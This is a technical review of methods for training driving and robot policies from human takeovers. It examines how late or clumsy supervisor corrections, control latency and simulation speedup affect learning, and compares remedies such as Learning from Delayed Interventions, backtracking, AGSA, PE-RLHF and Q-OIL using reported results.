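When a supervisor overcorrects, the harm comes from their own driving. If the car drifts left, the supervisor steers right. Because of the 0.3-second latency, the car keeps steering right for at least 6 recorded steps after it reaches the centre, or 12 at k = 2, unless the supervisor has learned to straighten the wheel early. A policy that copies those steps learns to steer away from the centre of the lane. The supervisor's next correction demonstrates recovery, but from an error that the supervisor caused.

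People's corrections can be poor even without added latency. *Q-OIL* scored each action by how long the task would take after it, relative to the best available action, which scored 1. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91, while actions during interventions averaged 3.16. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from completing its task than when the person took over. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

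These scores may somewhat understate how well people did, because a trained program supplied the estimate of the best action and people sometimes chose a different but workable solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. Low-quality corrections still affected learning. HG-DAgger was competitive with the other methods when a scripted supervisor corrected the robot perfectly, but it fell behind as the corrections got worse.

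Handover can add another error. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can cause an abrupt jump in the robot's posture and worse performance afterwards. Similarly, if a remote steering wheel is pointing straight ahead while the car is in a bend, the first human action in the log may be a sudden straightening that the supervisor never intended.

### What happens when a supervisor tolerates more error?

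Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of late takeovers by training HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the supervisor intervened. The learner was a simulated humanoid with many joints. It is too difficult for people to control, so a trained program supervised it. As in the threshold model described earlier, the program took over when the policy's recent errors added up to more than a set tolerance. Each error was the squared difference between the policy's action and the program's.

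| Delay in the dataset | Reward | Termination figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

The termination figure measures how often a run ended early, though the paper does not give its unit. It tripled from low to high delay, and the reward fell by a fifth. These differences are well outside the reported variation, but the results for average delay overlap with those for both low and high delay.

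In this test, "delay" means how much error the supervisor tolerated before taking over, not seconds of latency. The high-delay supervisor, a program, saw every error immediately but waited for more to accumulate, and it always responded expertly once it took over. Latency delays the takeover and also worsens the steering that follows. The result therefore shows only the harm from intervening late, and latency could cause more harm than that.

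The experiment also used a humanoid, which has little time to recover once it loses its balance, whereas a car that has drifted within its lane can often slow down. It is good evidence that late interventions can make a policy worse, but not that they would triple a car's crash rate.

### Learning a cost from when people intervene

Zhu and colleagues also propose a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions, which is meant to identify which of the steps before a takeover were to blame. The supervisor rates how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash), and the method uses this rating as a stand-in for α, the amount of error the supervisor tolerated.

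The method then compares pairs of driving segments, one that led to a takeover and one that did not. It assumes that the first was worse, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first segment as during the second:

error in first segment > α in first segment ≥ α in second segment ≥ error in second segment

Without this condition, the comparison could be wrong, because a distracted supervisor might let terrible driving continue while an attentive one might take over after a small mistake.

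From many such pairs, a neural network learns a cost for each action in each situation. Training adjusts the costs to make this probability high:

probability that the first segment is worse = e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the total costs of the two segments. If C₁ is 3 and C₂ is 1, the probability is 88%. The method works without first deciding which of the 26 steps in the drifting example were bad. It learns high costs for actions that occur mainly before takeovers and keeps costs low for actions that are also common in undisturbed driving.

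These comparisons rank segments but do not fix the scale of the costs. The researchers therefore add random noise to the supervisor's recorded actions and train the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Finally, they train the policy to minimise:

(cost of the policy's action)² + (policy's action − human's action)²

The second term applies only where the human was driving, but the first applies everywhere. The policy can therefore learn from the steps before a takeover, even though nobody demonstrated the right action in those steps. Another term, not shown, keeps the network's weights small.

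The researchers tested the method with human supervisors in three simple traffic simulations. In one, the car had to travel as far as possible along a busy four-lane highway. In the other two, it had to pass through a roundabout or turn left across traffic at an intersection. The supervisors intervened more than 2,200 times on the highway, about 800 at the roundabout and about 1,000 at the intersection. In the table, a drive "ended early" if the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

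| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Human preferences between segments | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
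| Cost learned from noise alone | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |

The distances are in the simulator's own units.

The new method was clearly best on the highway and somewhat better at the roundabout. At the intersection, the differences were about as large as the normal variation in results. Other cars there often crashed into each other and blocked the road, which limited how many drives any policy could complete.

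Expert Intervention Learning did worst on the highway, where its policy drove faster than the others in the table and every drive ended early. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that driving without an intervention is good. When takeovers came late, that assumption made the learned costs too low, so the policy took risks. However, fewer roundabout drives ended early with this method than with HG-DAgger, so the assumption does not always cause such a severe failure.

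Part of the highway improvement came from additional data. The researchers also recorded drives that nobody supervised and automatically gave any that ended early a rating of 4. Without these drives, 50% of the new method's test drives ended early instead of 34%. The 50% is the fairer comparison with HG-DAgger's 85%, because HG-DAgger cannot use unsupervised driving. The improvement also depended on the supervisors' ratings, since 58% of drives ended early when the researchers replaced each rating with the level of tolerance they had asked for.

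These traffic tests compare learning methods on delayed human data, but they do not compare early takeovers with late ones. They show that a method can do better by allowing for delay, but not how much worse the delay made each policy.

The method would also need changes to handle latency. It assigns zero cost to the supervisor's own driving, so it treats every overcorrection as perfect. It also considers only a limited number of steps before a takeover. The paper's example window of 30 steps would cover all 26 faulty steps at k = 1 but miss 22 of the 52 at k = 2.

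The ratings could also be misleading. A rating of 2 can mean the car would have crashed within 10 steps. At 20 steps a second, that is half a second, the same as the round-trip latency measured in Luxembourg. A remote supervisor who saw the car in that state and reacted instantly would still be too late to prevent the crash.

### A takeover 0.3 seconds later

Even a short delay can stop a supervisor from preventing a collision. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) used a program with access to the exact positions of surrounding road users to supervise a driving policy in the CARLA simulator. The program normally takes over when braking along the planned path would no longer prevent a collision but another manoeuvre, such as braking while moving sideways, still would.

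With this timing, the car hit the road user that had prompted the takeover in 11.1% of cases. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised this to 28.0%. Taking over up to 0.3 seconds earlier than normal made no clear difference.

At k = 3, a supervisor who reacts 0.1 seconds more slowly intervenes 0.3 simulated seconds later. But the program already waited until late in the emergency to intervene, so a supervisor who usually steps in several seconds before danger would lose less from the same delay.

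Few people could supervise this way. The researchers replayed drives that had ended in a crash and checked when the program would have taken over. Among drives where its first takeover would have come in the last 2 seconds, the median was 0.72 seconds before impact. A human with an effective delay of 1.3 seconds who waited for the same cue would respond more than half a second after the crash.

The rates of 11.1% and 28.0% describe rescues during data collection, not the safety of the final policy. Zhong and colleagues did not train a policy on the delayed takeovers. They also normally leave takeovers that end in a collision out of the training data, so a failed rescue reduces the data without adding a bad example.

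Another of their tests shows that the examples get worse as a crash approaches. The researchers took moments shortly before recorded crashes, had the program plan a response to each, and predicted the result. Between 1.6 and 2 seconds before impact, 95.4% of the plans avoided the collision, but in the last 0.4 seconds only 58.0% did. A policy that copied every plan from those last moments would learn many manoeuvres that fail. The predictions assume that other road users do not react, so the true percentages may differ.

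The paper also has some evidence on the final policy. Additional training with the full method raised the policy's success rate on test routes from 65.2% to 73.3%. The researchers then left out the runs in which the program took over before a crash, and kept those in which it took over only after a crash or another violation, or when the car was stuck. The policy trained on these runs succeeded on 65.6% of routes, almost no improvement over the original 65.2%.

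The smaller amount of data does not explain this, because the policy still succeeded on 71.8% of routes when the researchers cut the full dataset to the same size. They trained only one policy for each of these comparisons, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The test also compares taking over before a crash with taking over afterwards, which is a much larger difference than 0.3 seconds. It supports the view that timing affects what a policy learns, but it does not measure the effect of each tenth of a second.

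### Could delay be a useful kind of noise?

When a supervisor corrects every slip immediately, the data contain few examples of how to recover from trouble. A slower supervisor provides more of these examples by letting the policy get into trouble before correcting it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that delay could therefore act as noise that makes the policy more robust.

Deliberate noise in demonstrations can improve the learned policy. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added noise to a supervisor's actions so that the data would include recoveries from small errors. On a real robot grasping objects in clutter, this improved performance by an average of 62% over behaviour cloning.

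There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) prove that a copied policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task in some systems, even if the expert's demonstrations are perfect. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding random noise while the expert acts can prevent this growth, because the data then include the expert's responses to situations slightly off the usual path.

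However, the expert is in control when researchers add this noise and responds to each disturbance as it happens, so the data contain a good action for every step. When an intervention is late, the faulty policy controls the car for the 26 or 52 steps before the takeover, and the data contain no good action for those steps. The proof also assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances, which is false if the car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 6 metres from a van.

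Researchers can also control how much noise they add to intervention data. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) matches the noise to the policy's errors at each moment. Supervision delay, however, is longest when the supervisor is distracted or the simulation is running fast, whether or not the policy needs practice recovering from errors.

Some evidence suggests that a policy benefits from encountering dangerous situations. Zhong and colleagues tried takeover rules adapted from *Learning from Mistakes*, which tended to trigger earlier than their own. The adapted rules produced about three times as much data, but the resulting policy succeeded on only 67.4% of routes, compared with 73.3% under their own rules. The researchers suspect that early takeovers kept the policy away from the dangerous situations it most needed to learn about. This is plausible, although the two versions also used different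 supervising programs, and replacing the program alone did not improve the result.

Dangerous situations were most useful when the data also included a better action for the moments before them. For crashes and other violations, Zhong and colleagues had their program work out what the car should have done in the preceding 2 seconds. Leaving out these corrected steps reduced the success rate by 5.6 percentage points. A human who takes over late does not provide these corrections, because they only demonstrate what to do from the takeover onwards.

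Late and imperfect takeovers can still be better than no additional data. Ren and colleagues trained their driving model to copy 11,162 segments with takeovers, recorded on real cars. Its success rate in reconstructed traffic scenes rose from 70.9% to 75.3%. Left turns across oncoming traffic improved most, from 42.6% to 63.8%.

The model did slightly worse when another car cut in (by 5 of 245 cases) and when it had to pass an obstacle with traffic approaching (by 1 of 49). Declines this small may be due to chance. The drivers were in the cars and faced neither control latency nor a sped-up simulation. The comparison was also with a model that received no further training, so it does not show that late takeovers improve a model as much as prompt ones.

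The humanoid experiment compared early and late takeovers, and the policy trained on the latest ones performed worst. This is the strongest evidence against treating delay as useful noise. The experiment doesn't show whether a few late takeovers among many prompt ones would help, because it compared only datasets with different average delays.

Randomly nudging the simulated steering while an attentive person drives can add recoveries to the data without relying on a slow supervisor. The nudges should be small enough to correct easily. The simulation should run at normal speed with as little latency as possible, or the person will also correct the nudges late and the policy will copy those late corrections.

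## Can a learning method allow for an unreliable supervisor?

A learning method can partly make up for late takeovers and clumsy driving, but it cannot correct a dangerous habit the supervisor never noticed unless another source of information reveals the danger. Zhu and colleagues' method, for example, relies on supervisors recognising afterwards how late they were. Other researchers have tried moving the correction to an earlier time, learning from the takeover but not from the human's driving, checking the human's action against a simple driving model, and letting the policy search for better actions than the human's.

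### Moving the correction back in time

A learning method can allow for a supervisor who responds 1.3 seconds late by editing the recording so that the response comes sooner. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* by interpolating the human's intervention back in time, a technique called backtracking. In the earlier example, a car drifts left for 26 steps before the supervisor steers right. Backtracking would replace some of those steps with a gradual change from the policy's steering to the supervisor's, so the policy gets an example of correcting a drift soon after it starts.

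Bi and colleagues also divided the policy into two parts. One chooses a sub-goal, a situation to reach a little later, and the other chooses actions that lead there. With this division, the exact moment of the takeover matters less. The method learned faster than typical methods of learning from demonstrations and performed better in the end.

Backtracking needs roughly the right delay. Too short a window misses the start of the error, and too long a window replaces reasonable driving with a correction the car did not yet need.

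Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a similar idea in a cruise control that learns a driver's preferred speeds. It stretches each pedal intervention backwards along the road:

new position = old position − 0.5 × (end of intervention − old position)

An intervention that covered 80 metres now starts 40 metres earlier and ends in the same place. The start can move earlier by at most 3 seconds of driving. The system then averages the result with its own planned speed, because people tend to overreact.

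In a simulator, 43 people intervened during 55% of the driving time with the ordinary cruise control and 23% with the learning version. Everyone used the ordinary version first, so practice may explain some of the drop. The system also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found hard to undo. Its formula is also poorly suited to remote supervision, because the size of the shift depends on how long the intervention lasted, not on how late it was. The formula would hardly shift a brief tap on the brake made after a long delay.

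Ren and colleagues do not need to know the delay. For each moment before a takeover, they make five copies of the path the car drove, with the human's correction starting 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier, and train a neural network to choose among them. They discard a copy if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees.

A good manoeuvre can become dangerous if it starts earlier. At 50 km/h, a right turn that starts 2.5 seconds early starts 35 metres before it should. In two of the paper's four illustrated scenes, some shifted paths left the drivable area. The network therefore also evaluates the deployed model's own 32 planned paths and three random variations of each.

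This scoring network learns to favour paths close to those recorded during undisturbed driving and after takeovers. For the 6 seconds before a takeover, it learns to score the recorded path below the alternatives. An alternative replaces the recorded path only within those 6 seconds and only if it scores clearly higher, which happened in 34% of cases. The driving model then learns to copy the edited data.

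The updated model succeeded in 81.6% of reconstructed traffic scenes, compared with 75.3% after copying the takeovers directly. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the figures were 72.3% and 63.8%. Further tests, on almost the same scenes, show which parts of the method mattered:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, shifts up to 2.5 seconds | 81.5% |
| Shifts up to 1.5 seconds | 75.9% |
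| One shift of 0.5 seconds | 75.3% |
| No random variations of the model's plans | 73.2% |
| Replacing a path wherever another scores higher | 79.4% |

Small shifts were barely better than direct copying, which suggests that many of the drivers' corrections were about 2 seconds late. But the five shifts did not help without the random variations, so the improvement depends on having good alternatives when an early correction is unsuitable.

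The scoring network does not have to be very accurate. On ordinary expert driving, it picked the candidate closest to the expert's path only 12% of the time, and its choices were off by an average of 1.56 metres, compared with 0.33 metres for the best candidates. When it could replace any path during autonomous driving, it changed 78% of them and the success rate fell (last row of the table), which is why the researchers limited its influence.

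These drivers faced no added latency or speedup. The five shifts would also cover the remote supervisor's effective delay of 1.3 seconds at k = 1. At k = 3 that delay is 3.9 seconds, so even the largest shift would leave the correction 1.4 seconds late.

### Learning from the takeover but not the driving

A supervisor may be right that the policy needs help but then drive badly. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, therefore stop the policy from copying the human at all. In their method, AGSA, a second program called the gating agent watches the policy and decides when to hand control to the human. The policy's reward is simple:

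reward = −1 for the last action before a handover, 0 for every other action

The human drives for four steps, which gets the car out of trouble but gives the policy nothing to imitate. They also say whether the request for help was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. The gating agent learns from both answers and asks for help when it estimates that the long-term result will be better with the human in control.

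The method handles late takeovers as well as wrong actions, because the gating agent has no human reaction time and the supervisor has time to judge its requests. In an earlier method, RLIF, the human decides when to take over and the policy gets the same penalty. If the human takes over after 26 steps of drifting, only the last step is penalised directly. Reinforcement learning has to pass the penalty back to the earlier steps, and it weakens with each step. With the usual discount of 0.99 per step, about 78% of the penalty reaches the first faulty step at k = 1 and about 60% at k = 2.

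Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with college students who had little or no experience with the MetaDrive simulator. To imitate remote operation, they added random control latency and random speedup during training. This is closer than Zhu and colleagues' study to the experiment proposed earlier. However, Xue and colleagues do not report the size of the delays and speedups or any comparison without them, so their results do not show how much harm either one did.

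Each method in the table trained for 20,000 steps. "Safety cost" counts collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Steps needing human attention | Safety cost in training | Test drives completed | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | gating agent | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |
| RLIF | human | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| PVP, which favours the human's actions | human | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
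| Failure detection, which imitates human timing | program | 9,400 | 66 | 0% | 1.9 |

AGSA's policy completed twice as many test drives as RLIF's, and the students found it much less demanding to supervise, but it was not clearly safer. Its safety cost per drive was higher, partly because it drove further. Reward mainly measures progress, and the safety cost per 100 points of reward was about 2.2 for AGSA and 2.3 for RLIF. AGSA's policy also failed in 60% of drives, so it is far from ready to drive alone.

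The researchers also used scripted supervisors of different skill levels to train simulated walking robots. In one task, the weakest supervisor performed at about 40% of the expert level, but its learner reached 83%. However, this supervisor's answers came from the simulator's true reward, so they were good even though its actions were poor. A tired human supervisor may give poor answers as well as poor actions.

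AGSA's mathematical guarantee is weak. When the human and the policy share control, their total reward is at least what the better of the two would earn driving alone, minus 2e/(1 − γ)², where e is the largest error in the program's model of human preferences. With γ = 0.99 and a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the total cannot exceed 100. An error of only 0.005 makes the subtracted term 100, so the guarantee becomes meaningless.

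Latency could also undermine the handover. HACO's experiments in the same simulator ran at ten steps a second, and at that rate the human's four steps of control last 0.4 seconds. With a round-trip latency of 0.5 seconds, control would return to the policy before the human's response to the request reached the car. Longer handovers might solve this, but increasing them from four steps to ten made the results worse in the walking tests.

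A more basic problem arises if the gating agent does not detect a danger. The human rates only the requests the agent makes, so the agent gets no feedback on a request it should have made but didn't. If the car then crashes, the policy's reward for that step is 0, the same as for good driving.

### Checking the human's action against a driving model

A late command can be wrong by the time it reaches the car, even if it suited the scene on the supervisor's screen. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, give the car a second option. During a takeover, their method, PE-RLHF, compares the human's action with one from a pair of standard traffic formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model sets the acceleration:

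acceleration = maximum acceleration × [1 − (speed / desired speed)^η − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

The constant η controls how acceleration tapers off near the desired speed. The car brakes when it gets closer to the vehicle ahead than the desired gap, which grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing on that vehicle. Under a second formula, MOBIL, the car changes lanes when the benefit to it, adjusted for the effect on drivers behind, is large enough.

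A group of neural networks then estimates how well the drive will go after each action. The car executes the human's action if its estimated value exceeds that of the driving model's action by a set margin. Otherwise, it executes the driving model's action. The networks learn to make these estimates from about 10,000 steps of human driving before the main training starts. The policy learns from the action the car executed, using rules much like HACO's. PE-RLHF may replace a command entirely, whereas the safety filters described earlier change it as little as safety allows.

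This could help with overcorrection, because the driving model responds to the car's current position and not to an old image.

The researchers compared "professional" and "amateur" supervisors. These labels mainly describe practice with the simulator, which was at least 20 hours for the professionals and less than 1 hour for the amateurs.

| Method | Supervisor | Safety violations in training | Test drives completed | Safety violations per test drive |
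|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | professional | 37 | 82% | 1.45 |
| HACO | amateur | 166 | 75% | 1.88 |
| PE-RLHF | professional | 17 | 85% | 0.47 |
| PE-RLHF | amateur | 35 | 83% | 0.77 |
| Driving model alone | none | none | 31% | 0.49 |

With PE-RLHF, an amateur's training session had about as few violations as a professional's with HACO. The driving model made this possible even though, on its own, it often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles and traffic cones because its formulas describe moving traffic. A fallback only has to be better than the human when the human is wrong, provided the value estimates identify those moments. If they wrongly favoured the fallback, the car might stop behind the parked van while the supervisor was trying to steer around it.

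The car accepted 60 to 70% of the professionals' actions throughout training. For amateurs, the share started at a similar level but fell almost to zero after about 25,000 steps. Huang and colleagues suspect fatigue or inconsistency. The value estimates, learned from early driving, may instead have become less reliable as the policy reached new situations. In either case, the amateurs' late takeovers mostly just switched on the driving model.

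According to the paper, the learned policy will perform at least as well as the driving model, however bad the human's feedback is. The proof assumes that the car always picks the better action, and it covers only takeovers. At other times the policy drives and the driving model cannot intervene. When a supervisor took over less often, test drives had 2.41 violations each, about five times as many as with the driving model alone, and the share completed fell from 85% to 58%. The researchers ran this test only once, but it suggests that PE-RLHF offers little protection against missed interventions. None of the paper's experiments added latency or speedup.

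### Searching for something better than the human showed

A policy can still learn from an imperfect correction. *Q-OIL* gives the policy a temporary bonus for actions taken while the human is in control, along with an ordinary reward for completing the task. The policy tries the human's approach first but can abandon it if another works better.

A simple bonus would have a serious side effect. Reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier actions, so the mistake that prompted the human's help would also start to look valuable. HACO had the same problem and solved it by charging a cost for takeovers. *Q-OIL* instead keeps two estimates of value. One includes only the task reward. The other guides the policy, and training moves it towards:

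task reward + bonus + γ × task-only value of the next situation

The bonus cannot spread back to the mistake because the next situation's value excludes it. With a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus increased, but with two estimates, results were stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The bonus also loses influence as the policy improves, because interventions become rarer.

Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated robot-arm tasks, and *Q-OIL* performed best. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. Learning only from the timing of takeovers protects a policy from bad demonstrations, but it discards the guidance that demonstrations provide.

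On a real robot arm with one supervisor, *Q-OIL* raised success by 10 to 50% on three tasks and needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used it to improve a pretrained model that controlled two arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the best alternative. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, though each method had only ten pouring attempts. The researchers did not add latency or speedup.

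The method depends on a reliable task reward. In one task, a program rewarded the robot after detecting a pen in a bowl. A similar reward for reaching a destination would not measure how closely a driving policy had passed a cyclist on the way. *Q-OIL* could then learn to pass cyclists too closely, even if the supervisor had shown it how to leave more room. Exploration also does little harm when a robot can pick up a pen it has dropped, but a driving policy would have to explore in a simulator or behind a separate safety system.

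### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Supervisor errors it can repair | What it needs | What happens if that is wrong | People, latency and speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier corrections (Ren and colleagues) | late and unnecessary takeovers | shifts as long as the delay, and a good way to score paths | the policy still reacts late, or copies an unsafe path | real drivers; neither added |
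| Learning from handovers (Xue and colleagues) | late takeovers, wrong actions | accurate human judgements and a gating agent that recognises danger | nobody takes over, and the policy gets no penalty | students; both added, sizes not given |
| Comparison with a driving model (Huang and colleagues) | wrong actions | a useful fallback and reliable value estimates | the car executes the worse action | professionals and amateurs; neither added |
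| Exploration with a bonus (*Q-OIL*) | wrong actions | a reward that covers safety as well as success | the policy learns dangers that the reward ignores | people supervising robot arms; neither added |

The delay is easier to handle in a simulator than on a real road, because the experimenter knows the latency and the speedup factor and can often work out from the log when the error began. The experimenter could therefore shift each correction back by the delay measured for that takeover, instead of by a fixed amount. Software would still have to check that the shifted manoeuvre was safe, because traffic may have been in a different place a few seconds earlier.

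The remedies could also work together. A driving model that ran all the time, not only during takeovers, could catch some errors that the supervisor missed. But it would also intervene unnecessarily, since the model that Huang and colleagues used would often stop for obstacles that a policy could safely drive around.

### When nobody notices the danger

When the policy overtakes a cyclist too closely and the supervisor does nothing, the log does not show whether the supervisor judged the pass safe or was distracted. A learning method works from the log, so it must treat both cases the same way and will be wrong in one of them. A better algorithm cannot fix this without additional information.

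Random misses do less harm than repeated ones, because the supervisor may catch similar cases. A supervisor who notices one close pass in five will intervene in about 10 of 50. The chance of missing all 50 is about 1 in 70,000, provided that the misses are independent. A method could learn from the 10 interventions to leave more room, as long as it does not count the other 40 passes as approval. But latency and speedup can cause the same miss repeatedly. If the video always freezes at one junction, or cyclists cross too quickly to notice at k = 3, more hours of supervision will not reveal the problem.

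Several of these methods count it as approval when the supervisor does not intervene. Huang and colleagues treat driving without a takeover as a sign that the policy is meeting human expectations. Ren and colleagues' scoring network learns to favour driving without takeovers, and only the 6 seconds before a takeover count against a path.

An independent check is easy to add in a simulator. The program tracks the position of every road user, so it can flag each pass that is too close, whether or not the supervisor reacts. But such rules catch only the dangers that somebody thought to define. For example, a car that speeds past a parked bus may break no distance rule, even though a child could step out from behind the bus.

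A second person could look for such cases by reviewing recordings at normal speed. If the supervisor and the reviewer each missed 20% of dangers independently, both would miss only 4%. The reviewer should watch a view reconstructed from the simulator's data, because if the supervisor missed the cyclist when the picture froze, someone watching a recording of that picture will miss the cyclist too.
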